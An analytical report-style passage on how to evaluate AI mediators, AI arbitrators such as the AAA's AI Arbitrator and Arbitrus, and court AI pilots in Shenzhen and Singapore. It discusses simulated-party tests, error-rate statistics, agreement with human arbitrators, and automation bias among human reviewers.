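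One study tested 12 models on 737 hostile Reddit threads. Three LLMs proposed principles of good mediation for each thread, a fourth merged them, and human annotators checked the resulting list. Llama-3-8B then scored each model's mediation against the list. Average scores ranged only from 7.8 out of 10 for a very small Llama model to 8.4 for two Claude 4.5 models. The scores may be so close because Llama-3-8B, which is much weaker than the Claude and GPT models it scored, couldn't distinguish good mediation from mediocre mediation. That seems a more likely explanation than Reddit quarrels being easy to calm.

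The researchers also had an LLM write the users' replies to some of the mediation messages. The replies contained fewer toxic words and exclamation marks, but the simulated users kept arguing almost as much.

To compare the LLMs with human mediators, Li and colleagues used messages that trained annotators had written for an earlier collection of online conflicts. The LLMs' messages were much longer and harder to read, though less likely to contain toxic words. The humans asked more questions, which may be an advantage, since asking the parties for their own solutions is among the techniques with the best results in research on human mediators. The comparison covers only the wording, and the human and AI messages came from different sets of threads, so it cannot show which messages would have calmed people down.

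### Too easy, or difficult in the wrong way

The best evidence that simulated people are too agreeable comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 LLM simulators brought the same 165 requests to an AI agent. The agent succeeded 64 percent of the time with people and up to 78 percent with simulators, which tended to give more details at the start and complain less when things went wrong. Telling one simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but made it a worse match for them overall.

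When LLMs played both sides of the jersey dispute, Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away far more often than people do, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever did. GPT-4.1 came closer. Kwon and colleagues report that it walked away at a rate of 22 percent, compared with 13 percent in 248 disputes between people. Anger also varied less across the simulated disputes than across those between people. A mediator's measured performance could therefore depend heavily on which model plays the parties.

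Giving LLMs personality profiles has not made them behave like people in disputes. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), LLMs with more agreeable profiles got worse deals, but personality had no significant effect on how well people did. People spent the early part of a dispute on the facts, while most of the LLMs went straight to proposals and made concessions sooner.

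*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) made simulated disputes harder to mediate by keeping only those that ended in impasse in all three runs without a mediator, and by hiding the parties' priorities from the mediator. It measured how much of the disagreement left without a mediator was removed when one took part. If an LLM rates agreement at 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the gain is (0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 33 percent. The best of eight mediators, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34 percent. Results from earlier simulations had looked far more favorable, with settlement rates of 80 to 90 percent, though that is a different measure.

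Every mediator did worse when both parties were told to be emotionally reactive. Human raters could usually tell which of two simulated parties was supposed to be more reactive, but this shows that the model follows the instruction, not that it gets angry the way people do. Yun and colleagues also gave some disputes a history five times longer, which tests whether a mediator can handle a grudge described in text. Financial stakes are harder to simulate, because a simulated client who accepts a $2,400 settlement never has to find the money. The simulation therefore cannot show whether a real client would pay.

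### One model in every role

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, DeepSeek-V3 plays the parties, mediates between them and rates the result. If it tends to favor splitting the difference, it may propose that as mediator, accept it as a party and rate it highly.

Checking one LLM's ratings against another's does little to rule this out. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On consensus, three different LLMs had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.54 with legal experts. The experts agreed with one another no better than they did with the LLMs, but the LLMs evidently have a common way of rating these mediations that the experts don't share. The experts' ratings of satisfaction help even less, because the experts were guessing how satisfied a simulated party was.

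There is some evidence against models outright favouring themselves. In SoCRATES, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties and scored the results, yet it came third as a mediator, behind models from OpenAI and Google. The scores it gave also correlated at 0.82 with those of two human experts. The choice of simulator can still affect results considerably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that switching the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 changed an agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

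An evaluator can look for this problem by having each model mediate between parties played by several different models. Suppose mediator A settles 80 percent of disputes when the parties are played by its own model family and 60 percent when they are played by B's, while mediator B settles 62 percent with A's family and 78 percent with its own. Both average 70 percent, but a test using only A's family would put A 18 points ahead. The judge should come from a third family, and people should score a sample of the same mediations.

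### Uses that survive these objections

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) concludes that simulated users may be believable enough to suggest what could go wrong, but are not accurate enough to estimate numbers. The same seems true of mediation. If an AI mediator tells a simulated contractor the client's secret limit, or announces a deal that one side has refused, it has a serious fault even though the parties were simulated. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of a mediator's quality than failing it, because real people may provoke failures that the simulated parties did not.

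Simulation is also useful for testing situations that are rare or would be wrong to stage with volunteers. A developer can see what the mediator does when one party threatens the other, or when a party says in a private session that she is afraid to refuse.

Comparing two versions of a mediator using simulated parties is risky because the simulation's errors may not affect both versions equally. Suppose one version proposes complete packages from the start and the other begins with questions. If simulated parties make proposals and concessions more quickly than people do, they may suit the first version better than real parties would. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

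### Predicting what people will do

The most convincing test of a simulation would be whether it predicts the outcomes of human mediations that its developers had not used to build or adjust it. None of the mediation studies above reports such a test. Chen and colleagues could have started on one, because their database records how the disputes ended. In the dispute over the flat, the real mediators proposed a refund based on 20,000 yuan per square metre, and both sides accepted. Chen and colleagues don't report whether their simulated parties reached a similar settlement. Published cases like this one may also have been in a model's training data, so the best test would use unpublished mediations.

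A simulation needs to predict which disputes end without a deal, what terms the parties reach in the others and how much difference the mediator makes. Overall accuracy at predicting settlement is a weak test. Most of the jersey disputes between two people ended in a deal, so a simulation that always predicted one would usually be right without being useful to an evaluator. Researchers could collect the data with an experiment modeled on Hale and Gratch's, which used human sellers. They could first run the new experiment with simulated sellers and publish their predictions.

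How lifelike the simulated parties need to be depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rates with people by an average of about 10 percentage points across levels of difficulty. Its rates with separate groups of people differed by about 8 points. Yet GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human in the study. Such a simulator might be good enough for estimating how many disputes will settle, but not for testing whether a mediator can calm an angry client.

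## Two AI arbitrators on offer: the AAA's and Arbitrus

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, opened its AI Arbitrator to real disputes in November 2025. A human arbitrator revises and signs every award. A start-up called Fortuna Arbitration had released Arbitrus in February 2025, and its makers presented it as fully automated. A company deciding whether to use either system has to rely largely on what the sellers have published.

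### From filing to award

At launch, the AAA's system took only two-party construction disputes decided on documents, without live witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025; the ICDR is the association's international centre). Both parties have to opt in. If the bathroom dispute qualified and the contractor and client both agreed, it would go through the six stages described on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page.

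1. Each side files a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on.
2. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and law, and that side confirms or corrects the summary.
3. The AI summarises the whole case, with a timeline, and both sides can comment for the human arbitrator's benefit.
4. The AI lists the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the list.
5. The AI analyses each issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
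6. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises, signs and issues.

The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award. If in stage 5 the AI attributes the supplier's email to the contractor, the client can't point out the mistake until the award is final, and by then a court is unlikely to correct it. Parties in an ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft either, but the AAA already has a written analysis that it could send to both sides at once for comments, at little extra cost.

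Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's chief executive, thinks the second stage could be a "game changer". In the AAA's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, an interview recorded shortly before the launch, she argues that people who feel heard will accept bad news, and that busy courts cannot check their understanding with each party like this. Tyler's research on voice supports her first point. But a good summary can make a party feel heard even if the AI later ignores what it summarised. An evaluator could test this by removing one of the client's corrections from the file and rerunning the later stages. If corrections that ought to matter never change the analysis, the second stage makes parties feel heard while doing little to ensure that the AI takes account of what they said.

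According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI analyses only what the parties file. This keeps web searches and gossip out of the case. It also seems to leave the AI unable to look up a suspicious citation, so the other side and the human arbitrator would have to catch false ones.

### What the system learned from past awards

Two months before the launch, AAA-ICDR (2025) reported that the AAA had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, helped build it. The underlying models come from OpenAI, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. McCormack said her team was up to about 80 AI agents, which are separate components that work across the life of a case.

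The AAA may have "trained" its system through written instructions rather than by altering the models. McCormack said that the AAA had turned its awards into a "handbook to train the agents", and the announcement mentions a library of legal prompts. If much of the training is in written instructions, an auditor could read them and look for a slanted rule, such as one that gives a contractor's daily log more weight than a client's photographs, which nobody can do with a model's internal numbers. The OpenAI models would still have their own biases, and a new model could have different ones. By December 2026 the AAA had reached release 1.6, so an audit of the launch version could already be out of date.

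### Savings claimed before the first award

The AAA says the system is 20 to 25 percent faster and at least 35 percent cheaper than its ordinary procedure for documents-only construction disputes. It has described these figures differently over time.

| When | Claimed savings | How described |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, before launch | 20–25% of time, 35% or more of cost | "Early testing" |
| February 2026 | An award in 30–45 days instead of 60–75 | Projection |
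| December 2026 | 20–25% of time, 35–45% of cost | "Early results" |

The first row comes from the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* and the second from the law firm Akin's report *International Arbitration*. Going from 60 days to 30 saves 50 percent, and going from 75 to 45 saves 40 percent. Both savings are about twice those in the other two rows, so the figures may cover different parts of the procedure.

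The AAA's original savings figures can't have come from awards, because there were none yet. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system still had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The savings figures on the AAA's page in December are nearly identical to those from before the launch. They may be correct, but real cases don't seem to have changed them.

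The AAA has since extended the system to commercial disputes. Its page shows the savings under a heading that covers commercial and construction cases, but the explanation further down attributes them to construction alone. The page also lists 17 human arbitrators and several prizes, but not the number of arbitral awards, so it is unclear whether the system has produced its first one since March.

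### What the AAA has tested

During development, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) had lawyers, law students and law professors try the system to find out what confused them. Arbitrators in a pilot commented on how it identified claims, weighed evidence and explained its analysis, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* video series. Such feedback can greatly improve a product, but it doesn't measure how often the drafts reach the right result, since an arbitrator who finds an explanation clear may simply agree with it.

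The most relevant test is an evaluation against completed cases before launch, with "human parity" as the benchmark. It is mentioned in slides that the AAA presented in March 2026, in UNCITRAL's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). The benchmark is sensible because human arbitrators make mistakes too. Agreement with human arbitrators is also a fair way to judge the system, since an AAA official described it as designed to replicate human judgment in a webinar summarised by Mayer Brown (2025). But neither the slides nor the AAA's announcements give any results.

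There is even less information about impartiality. The AAA says it evaluates performance to identify potential bias, but it doesn't say how or what it found, so a customer can't tell whether it has run any swap tests.

### A practice run for one party

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submissions and returns a simulated, non-binding decision. A contractor might learn from it that his claim is weak and settle before spending money on lawyers. The simulator was due in June for commercial and construction disputes, according to the law firm Dechert.

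The simulator receives only one side's account, and Suttle and Lillis found that one-sided argument easily sways some LLMs. If the simulator is easily swayed, the contractor and the client could each run it, see a simulated win, and become less willing to settle. The AAA could check for this by comparing simulated decisions with the actual awards in the same disputes, once there are enough awards to compare.

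A party could also use the simulator to rehearse. If the AAA allows repeated runs, a company could try ten versions of its brief and file the one that does best. Parties that arbitrate often would benefit most. Rehearsing would be harmless if the best version won by explaining the facts more clearly, but it might win only because of its wording.

The same feature could help an independent auditor run swap tests on invented disputes. The tests would show how a name or a tone affects the shared reasoning, but not how the full procedure treats two opposing parties.

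### Arbitrus and its 100 hypothetical disputes

*We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) announced a system that "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now" and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. The makers of Arbitrus told LawNext that it was the first end-to-end AI arbitration system (*Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs*, 2025). The company's rules (Fortuna Arbitration, 2025) include a section on the arbitrator's use of AI, which leaves some doubt about whether a person ever takes part.

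The tenfold saving depends on the size of the dispute. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues imagine an efficient human arbitrator who charges $500 an hour and spends 21 hours on a dispute worth less than $75,000. That comes to $10,500, about the same as the flat fee, though they add that Arbitrus can do the job for half as much. They also say most human arbitrations cost far more than their example.

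To test Arbitrus, they ran it on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded the opinions it wrote. They report three results.

- No hallucinations, such as invented cases.
- No incomplete responses. LawNext reports this as complete coverage of the issues in every dispute.
- Two ungrounded sources, a term that in research on legal AI generally refers to a lack of proper support for what the text asserts.

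The scale therefore counts defects in the opinions. It can reveal serious faults in an arbitrator, such as making up law or skipping an argument, but none of the three counts measures whether the right party won. An opinion could cite only genuine sources, discuss every issue and still blame the wrong person for the cracked tiles. The counts also don't compare the system with human arbitrators, which the claim of equal performance would need.

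The graders also had a stake in the result. Gandall was Fortuna's chief executive and McLaren its chief technology officer, and the title invites readers to buy the product. They may have graded honestly, but whether a source supports a sentence is often a matter of judgment, and an outside lawyer who did not know which system wrote the opinion would be a more credible grader.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results cast doubt on Gandall and colleagues' argument that AI leaves no room for subjectivity unless someone raises its randomness setting. Running each of the 100 disputes several times would have shown whether Arbitrus gives consistent answers.

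Fortuna was more cautious than the AAA about telling parties in advance how its system would rule. The makers of Arbitrus had imagined this feature but did not offer it at launch. American law lets a court cancel an award for "evident partiality", and the makers thought it unsettled whether giving one side an advance ruling would count. The AAA's simulator comes close to offering advance rulings, although the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* stresses that the simulator is separate from the arbitration procedure and serves only for planning. A losing party that learns its opponent rehearsed on a system with the same reasoning may still ask a court to consider whether this counts as evident partiality.

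Fortuna released Arbitrus in February 2025, as Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* reported. It is unclear whether Arbitrus has decided any real disputes. Arbitration is usually private, so it could have issued awards without the public learning of them. The public evidence for its quality is the pre-launch test on hypothetical disputes.

### What zero errors can rule out

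A system that makes no errors in 100 disputes may still make them regularly. If each dispute has the same chance p of producing an error, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| True error rate | Chance of no errors in 100 disputes |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A system that invents a source in one award out of 50 would still complete 100 disputes without a hallucination 13 percent of the time. Statisticians usually rule out a rate when it would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. If p is the share of awards with a hallucination, setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03, so zero hallucinations in 100 disputes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

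A quick version of this calculation, the rule of three, divides three by the number of trials without an error. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, Fortuna would need about 3,000 error-free disputes. By the same standard, if the two ungrounded sources came from different opinions, as many as 6 percent of opinions could contain an ungrounded source.

The bound also assumes that the graders catch every error. If they notice only 70 percent of hallucinations, finding none in 100 disputes is compatible with a true rate of about 4 percent. The bound also applies only to disputes like those in the test. Hypothetical disputes usually have tidy facts, while the client's file may include three contradictory emails and an unreadable invoice.

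### Comparing an AI with two human arbitrators

A sound test of the AAA's "human parity" would have two human arbitrators and the AI decide the same case files independently, then check whether the AI agrees with the humans as often as they agree with each other.

The evaluator also has to correct for agreement by chance. Suppose the first human arbitrator finds for the contractor in 140 of 200 files. An AI that always finds for the contractor, without reading anything, will agree with that arbitrator 70 percent of the time.

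Cohen's kappa makes the correction. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then divides by the largest value that difference could have:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here is how the results might look when a second human arbitrator and a more careful AI decide the 200 files.

| | Second human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with first human that contractor wins | 120 | 135 |
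| Agrees with first human that client wins | 40 | 15 |
| Finds for contractor where first human found for client | 20 | 45 |
| Finds for client where first human found for contractor | 20 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 75% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 58% | 66% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Both humans find for the contractor 70 percent of the time, so chance agreement between them is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The AI finds for the contractor 90 percent of the time, so its chance agreement with the first human is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The second human agrees with the first 80 percent of the time, and the AI does so 75 percent of the time. A seller could truthfully advertise the 75 percent figure, but after correcting for chance agreement, the AI's score is about half the second human's.

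The second human's decisions differ from the first's in 40 files, and 20 of those differences favour each side. The AI's decisions differ from the first human's in 50 files, and 45 of those differences favour the contractor. This is strong evidence that the AI and the first human apply different standards, though it doesn't show which is right. A panel of experienced arbitrators could reread the 45 files without knowing who had decided what. The evaluator should also compare the sums awarded, as in a swap test.

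The AAA could run this test more cheaply than most organizations, because each of its completed cases already has one human decision and it would need to pay only one more arbitrator per file. At $500 an hour and ten hours a file, 200 files would cost $1 million. That is a lot for a pilot, but not for a system meant to decide thousands of disputes. A smaller sample would cost less and still reveal large differences. The test cases must not be among the 1,500 awards that the system learned from, because it might do well on those just by reproducing the original decisions.

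The AAA plans to monitor the system's accuracy once it is in use, partly through human arbitrators' edits to its drafts. These edits are worth recording, but they can't replace independent decisions. If arbitrators accept 95 percent of drafts unchanged, the drafts may be excellent, or the arbitrators may be deferring to them.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) relies heavily on its human arbitrators, who are responsible for finding and correcting any errors before they sign. It emphasises that the AI decides nothing. But in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, it also says that the AI proposes outcomes for arbitrators to validate, and that this influence is intentional. How much protection the arbitrators offer depends on what happens when a proposal is wrong.

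Experiments in other professions are discouraging. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to about 45 percent, so expertise reduced the problem but did not remove it.

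A better AI can also make its users less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice of differing quality on job applications. Those with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they put in less effort. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more. Review at the AAA might therefore become weaker as its system improves.

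The closest evidence on legal drafting comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), in which Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had law students complete legal tasks with and without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview did better work overall, but their work contained more hallucinations than the work of students without AI. Students who used a legal tool that retrieves real sources had about as many hallucinations in their work as those without AI. The models are old and students have less experience than arbitrators, but all of these students could have checked the text before submitting it.

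In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who received a score for each offender's risk of committing another crime. The judges often departed from what the score implied, especially to be lenient with young defendants. An arbitrator would probably find it harder to depart from a draft award, because it comes with reasons and is ready to sign.

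Even an arbitrator who rewrites the reasons may stay close to the draft's figure. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich asked federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. The judges awarded an average of about $1.25 million. Other judges, who first ruled on a plainly unfounded motion arguing that his claim was worth less than $75,000, awarded an average of $882,000. A reasoned figure from the arbitrator's own system could well have a larger effect than a baseless one from a party.

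None of these experiments used the AAA's procedure, in which the arbitrator edits the AI's list of issues and comments on its analysis before any draft exists. This procedure may keep arbitrators more alert than handing them a finished award would. But the AI frames the dispute first, and an arbitrator may not notice that an issue is missing from a tidy list. Having the arbitrator read the file and write down the issues before seeing the AI's list would reduce this risk.

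The AAA could measure deference directly. Suppose it takes 300 completed files on which arbitrators could reasonably differ and assigns them at random to three groups of 100. The arbitrator receives a competent draft favouring the contractor in the first group, a competent draft favouring the client in the second, and no draft in the third. If the contractor wins 80, 45 and 60 files respectively, the draft's direction has changed the result in about 35 percent of disputes. A second experiment could plant mistakes in the drafts, such as a wrong date or an email attributed to the wrong person, and count how many the arbitrators find. Both experiments would use old files, so neither would harm a real party.

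Such experiments would also help to answer a question that Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises about a Canadian award that a court set aside for overreliance on AI. If there are no invented citations, how could anyone tell that an arbitrator had relied on AI too much? Comparisons across hundreds of files can reveal overreliance that may never be visible in a single award.

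Lawyers who discussed the AAA's system in Mealey's (2026) said that the human arbitrator must actively edit the system's draft rather than just endorse it. A commenter on the website of ACR-GNY, a New York group for dispute resolution professionals, worried that thorough review could use up the savings. That seems too pessimistic. The efficient arbitrator in Fortuna's footnote spends five hours on briefs and ten on writing the opinion. A reviewer who spent the same five hours on the briefs and four more checking a draft would take nine hours instead of 15, a saving of 40 percent. The AAA's claimed savings are therefore compatible with careful review, but careless review could also produce them, so the AAA should record how long arbitrators spend on the parties' documents as well as on the draft.

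### Old awards and returning customers

The argument for these systems is strongest for small claims. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* points out that arbitrating a low-value construction claim with many documents is often prohibitively expensive. The firm thinks that starting with such claims lets the AAA measure results and build trust before it expands. McCormack adds that an AI can address every issue, whereas parties used to complain to her court that the lower court had not ruled on one of theirs. A contractor who would otherwise write off $3,000 may reasonably prefer an imperfect arbitrator he can afford, but his client has less reason to welcome one, since she would probably keep the money if he couldn't afford to arbitrate.

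Critics worry about what the system has learned from its 1,500 awards. Best Lawyers asks which cases they were and who won them. Suppose contractors won 80 percent of the past invoice disputes because they had kept good records. Even if every award was correct, the system could learn that contractors usually win, and might then favor a contractor whose records are poor. Testing the system on other awards from the same period could miss this if those contractors also kept good records. A better test would compare the AI's decisions with those of human arbitrators on files in which the contractor's evidence is weak.

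The commenter on the ACR-GNY site wants the AAA to disclose enough for parties to raise a challenge for bias. The AAA could do so without identifying anyone by publishing how it chose the awards, how many arbitrators wrote them, and how often owners, contractors and subcontractors won. Critics could use this information to decide where to look for bias, though it wouldn't prove bias on its own.

The AAA also has an interest in keeping its customers because, although it is a not-for-profit, it depends on companies continuing to name it in their contracts. In the AAA's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, chief revenue officer Frank Rossi described strong interest in the AI Arbitrator from long-standing customers. In a separate lawsuit, consumers accuse the AAA of monopolising consumer arbitration. According to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly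 Suit Tossed*, the AAA asked an Arizona court in November 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. None of this shows that the AI favours regular customers.

Both sides must opt in, which offers some protection because a party that distrusts the system can refuse it. But the parties can also agree in advance through a contract clause, and a client who signs a contractor's standard contract may not notice the clause or be able to change it. The risk is smaller between two construction companies, since both may arbitrate often and have lawyers who read such clauses.

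The AAA could test whether its system favours regular customers, because it has records of who has appeared before it and what each draft recommended. It could have second arbitrators decide a sample of files without seeing the drafts or the parties' names, then compare their decisions with the AI's separately for regular customers and newcomers. If the drafts favoured regular customers more than the second arbitrators did, that would be a much better reason for concern than the AAA's need for revenue.

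## Court pilots in Shenzhen and Singapore

Some courts now use LLMs to assist judges. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, in southern China, has a system that drafts judgments. Singapore's Small Claims Tribunals use tools developed with the legal AI company Harvey to translate documents and summarise cases. A human decides each case in both places, so an evaluator has to find out how much the AI's text influences the decision.

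### Estonia has no robot judge

Estonia's Ministry of Justice has denied a widely repeated story that the country went further and built a "robot judge" to decide small claims. The story goes back to a *Wired* article from March 2019, which the ministry called misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022). The ministry said that the country's public sector had never had such a project or "even an ambition" to start one.

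The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment procedure, a simple way for creditors to claim a debt. One department in one courthouse ran the procedure and handled about half of Estonia's civil cases. Software already generated and sent the documents. The ministry's two machine-learning projects at the time transcribed hearings and anonymised judgments. Automating a debt procedure still requires careful testing because people can lose such cases without anyone weighing the merits, as Utah's defaults show.

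### From filing to draft judgment in Shenzhen

Shenzhen's court began testing its AI system in January 2024 and launched it on 28 June. By then the system had helped with 291,000 filings and written 11,600 first drafts, according to Shenzhen Government Online. It covers 85 steps in civil, administrative and criminal cases. *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet by the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (立法會秘書處) for legislators visiting Shenzhen, describes how the system works.

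1. The system checks whether a new case meets the requirements for filing.
2. It organises the documents so that the judge can get through them faster.
3. It analyses the case, suggests relevant rules and outlines the hearing.
4. The judge confirms the key information and decides the result.
5. The system drafts a judgment to match, which the judge revises.

The judge must review every stage, and the system keeps a record of the process. The fact sheet mentions no stage at which the parties can see or correct the AI's analysis.

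The system can also analyse what people say during a hearing and point out inconsistencies. In China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025), a judge recalls it finding discrepancies in loan agreements, which prompted further questions and helped to resolve a long-running dispute in one hearing. The AI can therefore influence a judge well before it drafts anything. If it reports five inconsistencies in the client's statement and none in the contractor's, the judge may spend most of the hearing questioning her, which would be reasonable if her statement really contained more. To check whether the system treats both sides equally, an evaluator could plant equally serious inconsistencies in both statements and count how many it reports for each.

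### Translation and summaries in Singapore

Singapore's tribunals hear over 10,000 cases a year, mostly disputes between consumers and suppliers over sums of up to S$20,000. Lawyers may not represent the parties. Rödl & Partner's *Singapore Courts to develop AI program to assist with claims* (2023) describes the original plan for a program like ChatGPT that would help people file or defend a claim. The tools released so far do less. The Singapore Judiciary's *Accessible justice in action* gives their release dates.

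- December 2024: parties can translate the claim form and the notice of consultation into Chinese, Malay or Tamil.
- March 2025: they can also translate witness statements, emails and other filed documents.
- 10 September 2025: tribunal magistrates and assistant registrars can generate case summaries.
- 2 December 2025: the parties can use the summary tool too.

The summary covers each side's position and evidence, and the issues in dispute. The Singapore Judiciary's *New Generative AI-powered Case Summarisation Tool to Help Small Claims Tribunals Users* says the tool gives no legal advice, and that the parties might settle once they understand each other better. If they don't settle, the magistrate decides the case.

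Neither announcement makes clear whether the parties and the magistrate read the same summary. An LLM can write a different one each time, so the client's version might include her complaint about the delay while the magistrate's leaves it out.

### What the two courts have published

The table draws on the courts' announcements and on official or press accounts of them.

| | Shenzhen | Singapore |
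|---|---|---|
| Volume | 170,000 file reviews and 160,000 draft documents by March 2025 | No count of summaries or translations |
| Time saved | Drafting takes under five minutes instead of an hour; cases close 38 days sooner on average | No figures |
| Errors | No error rate | "Tested extensively", but no results |
| User feedback | Praise from a judge | A customer satisfaction award for the whole online platform |
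| Bias | No test reported | No test reported |
| Effect on outcomes | Appeal rate down 24% | No figures |

Singapore's courts won the satisfaction award in November 2025, before parties could use the summaries, so it is not evidence of how useful the summaries are to them.

Shenzhen has published much more, but its figures are hard to interpret. Its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). But the AI system had already been running for half of 2024, so its introduction is unlikely to explain the whole increase. From July to September 2024, the courts resolved 31 percent more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier, while the number per judge rose by 48.5 percent. If both figures cover the same judges, there were about 12 percent fewer judges, which accounts for part of the rise per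 judge.

The 2025 figure also gives a rough idea of how closely judges can check the AI's work. A judge who works 250 eight-hour days and handles 744 cases has about 2.7 hours for each, including the hearing. That may be enough for an undisputed loan case, but not for checking the AI's account of a long file.

The fall in appeals might mean that judgments have improved, but a change in the mix of cases could also produce it. Suppose parties appeal 4 percent of simple cases and 16 percent of complex ones. If half of all cases are simple, the appeal rate is 10 percent. If the court then clears a backlog and the share of simple cases rises to 70 percent, the appeal rate drops to 7.6 percent, a fall of 24 percent, even though the rate for each type of case hasn't changed. Well-written reasons might also discourage people from appealing a wrong decision. The court could help readers distinguish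 these explanations by publishing appeal rates for each type of case and how often appeals succeed.

Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, offer a possible explanation for Shenzhen's focus on totals. They argue that courts in common law countries such as the United States and Britain judge reliability by accuracy in the individual case, which the opposing parties can contest. Chinese courts, they say, care more about the reliability of the whole system under central supervision, and understand transparency as letting supervisors see what happens. But supervisors also need bias tests, because a system that treats otherwise identical rich and poor parties differently is inconsistent under either idea of reliability. *LLMs on Trial* found such differences in general-purpose models, and the Shenzhen court could run the same kind of test on its own system.

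In September 2025, Liu Guixiang, a senior judge on China's Supreme People's Court, named bias and lack of transparency among the dangers of AI (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). In March 2026, the court's president, Zhang Jun, warned that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness (Caixin, 2026, *Two Sessions*). The 2026 budget of the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court (深圳市中级人民法院) includes a goal to integrate AI more closely into the court's work, but none of the court's published performance targets concerns the AI's accuracy or impartiality.

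### Reasons written to fit the decision

The AAA's AI proposes an outcome, and the arbitrator may defer to it. Shenzhen's judges decide first, which should reduce that risk. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a pattern in which the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it and the judge revises them. They expect this pattern to last however good AI becomes, because judges will remain accountable for the result. But they also suggest that the pattern could amplify judges' errors and biases by reinforcing what the judges already believe. Their experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence.

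The concern is still plausible. A judge inclined to find for the contractor may discover, while writing the reasons, that there is no good answer to the client's argument about the delay. If the judge instead asks an LLM to justify the decision, it will probably produce an answer, and the judge may become more confident without having thought any harder.

The court could test this with completed files. Each judge would record a provisional decision. The court would then randomly assign the judge to write the reasons alone, with an AI draft supporting the decision, or with that draft and the best case for the other side. If judges change their minds less often with the supporting draft than when they write alone, the draft is probably entrenching their first impressions. A panel that doesn't know which judges had which help could assess whether the changes were improvements. If the third option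 works best, the court could easily adopt it.

The question will matter more as courts adopt AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 孟 and 刘, 2026), a guide from a group that includes the Shenzhen court, warns that agents could hollow out judges' core powers. A judge may formally make every decision but still depend on an agent to choose which documents and issues to look at.

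### How a summary can tilt a case

Singapore's courts grade uses of AI on a traffic-light scale and rate translation and summaries green, as purely assistive, according to the law firm TSMP's *Judge, AI*. Summarising carries less risk than drafting a judgment, but a summary has to leave things out, and an omission can change the outcome of a case.

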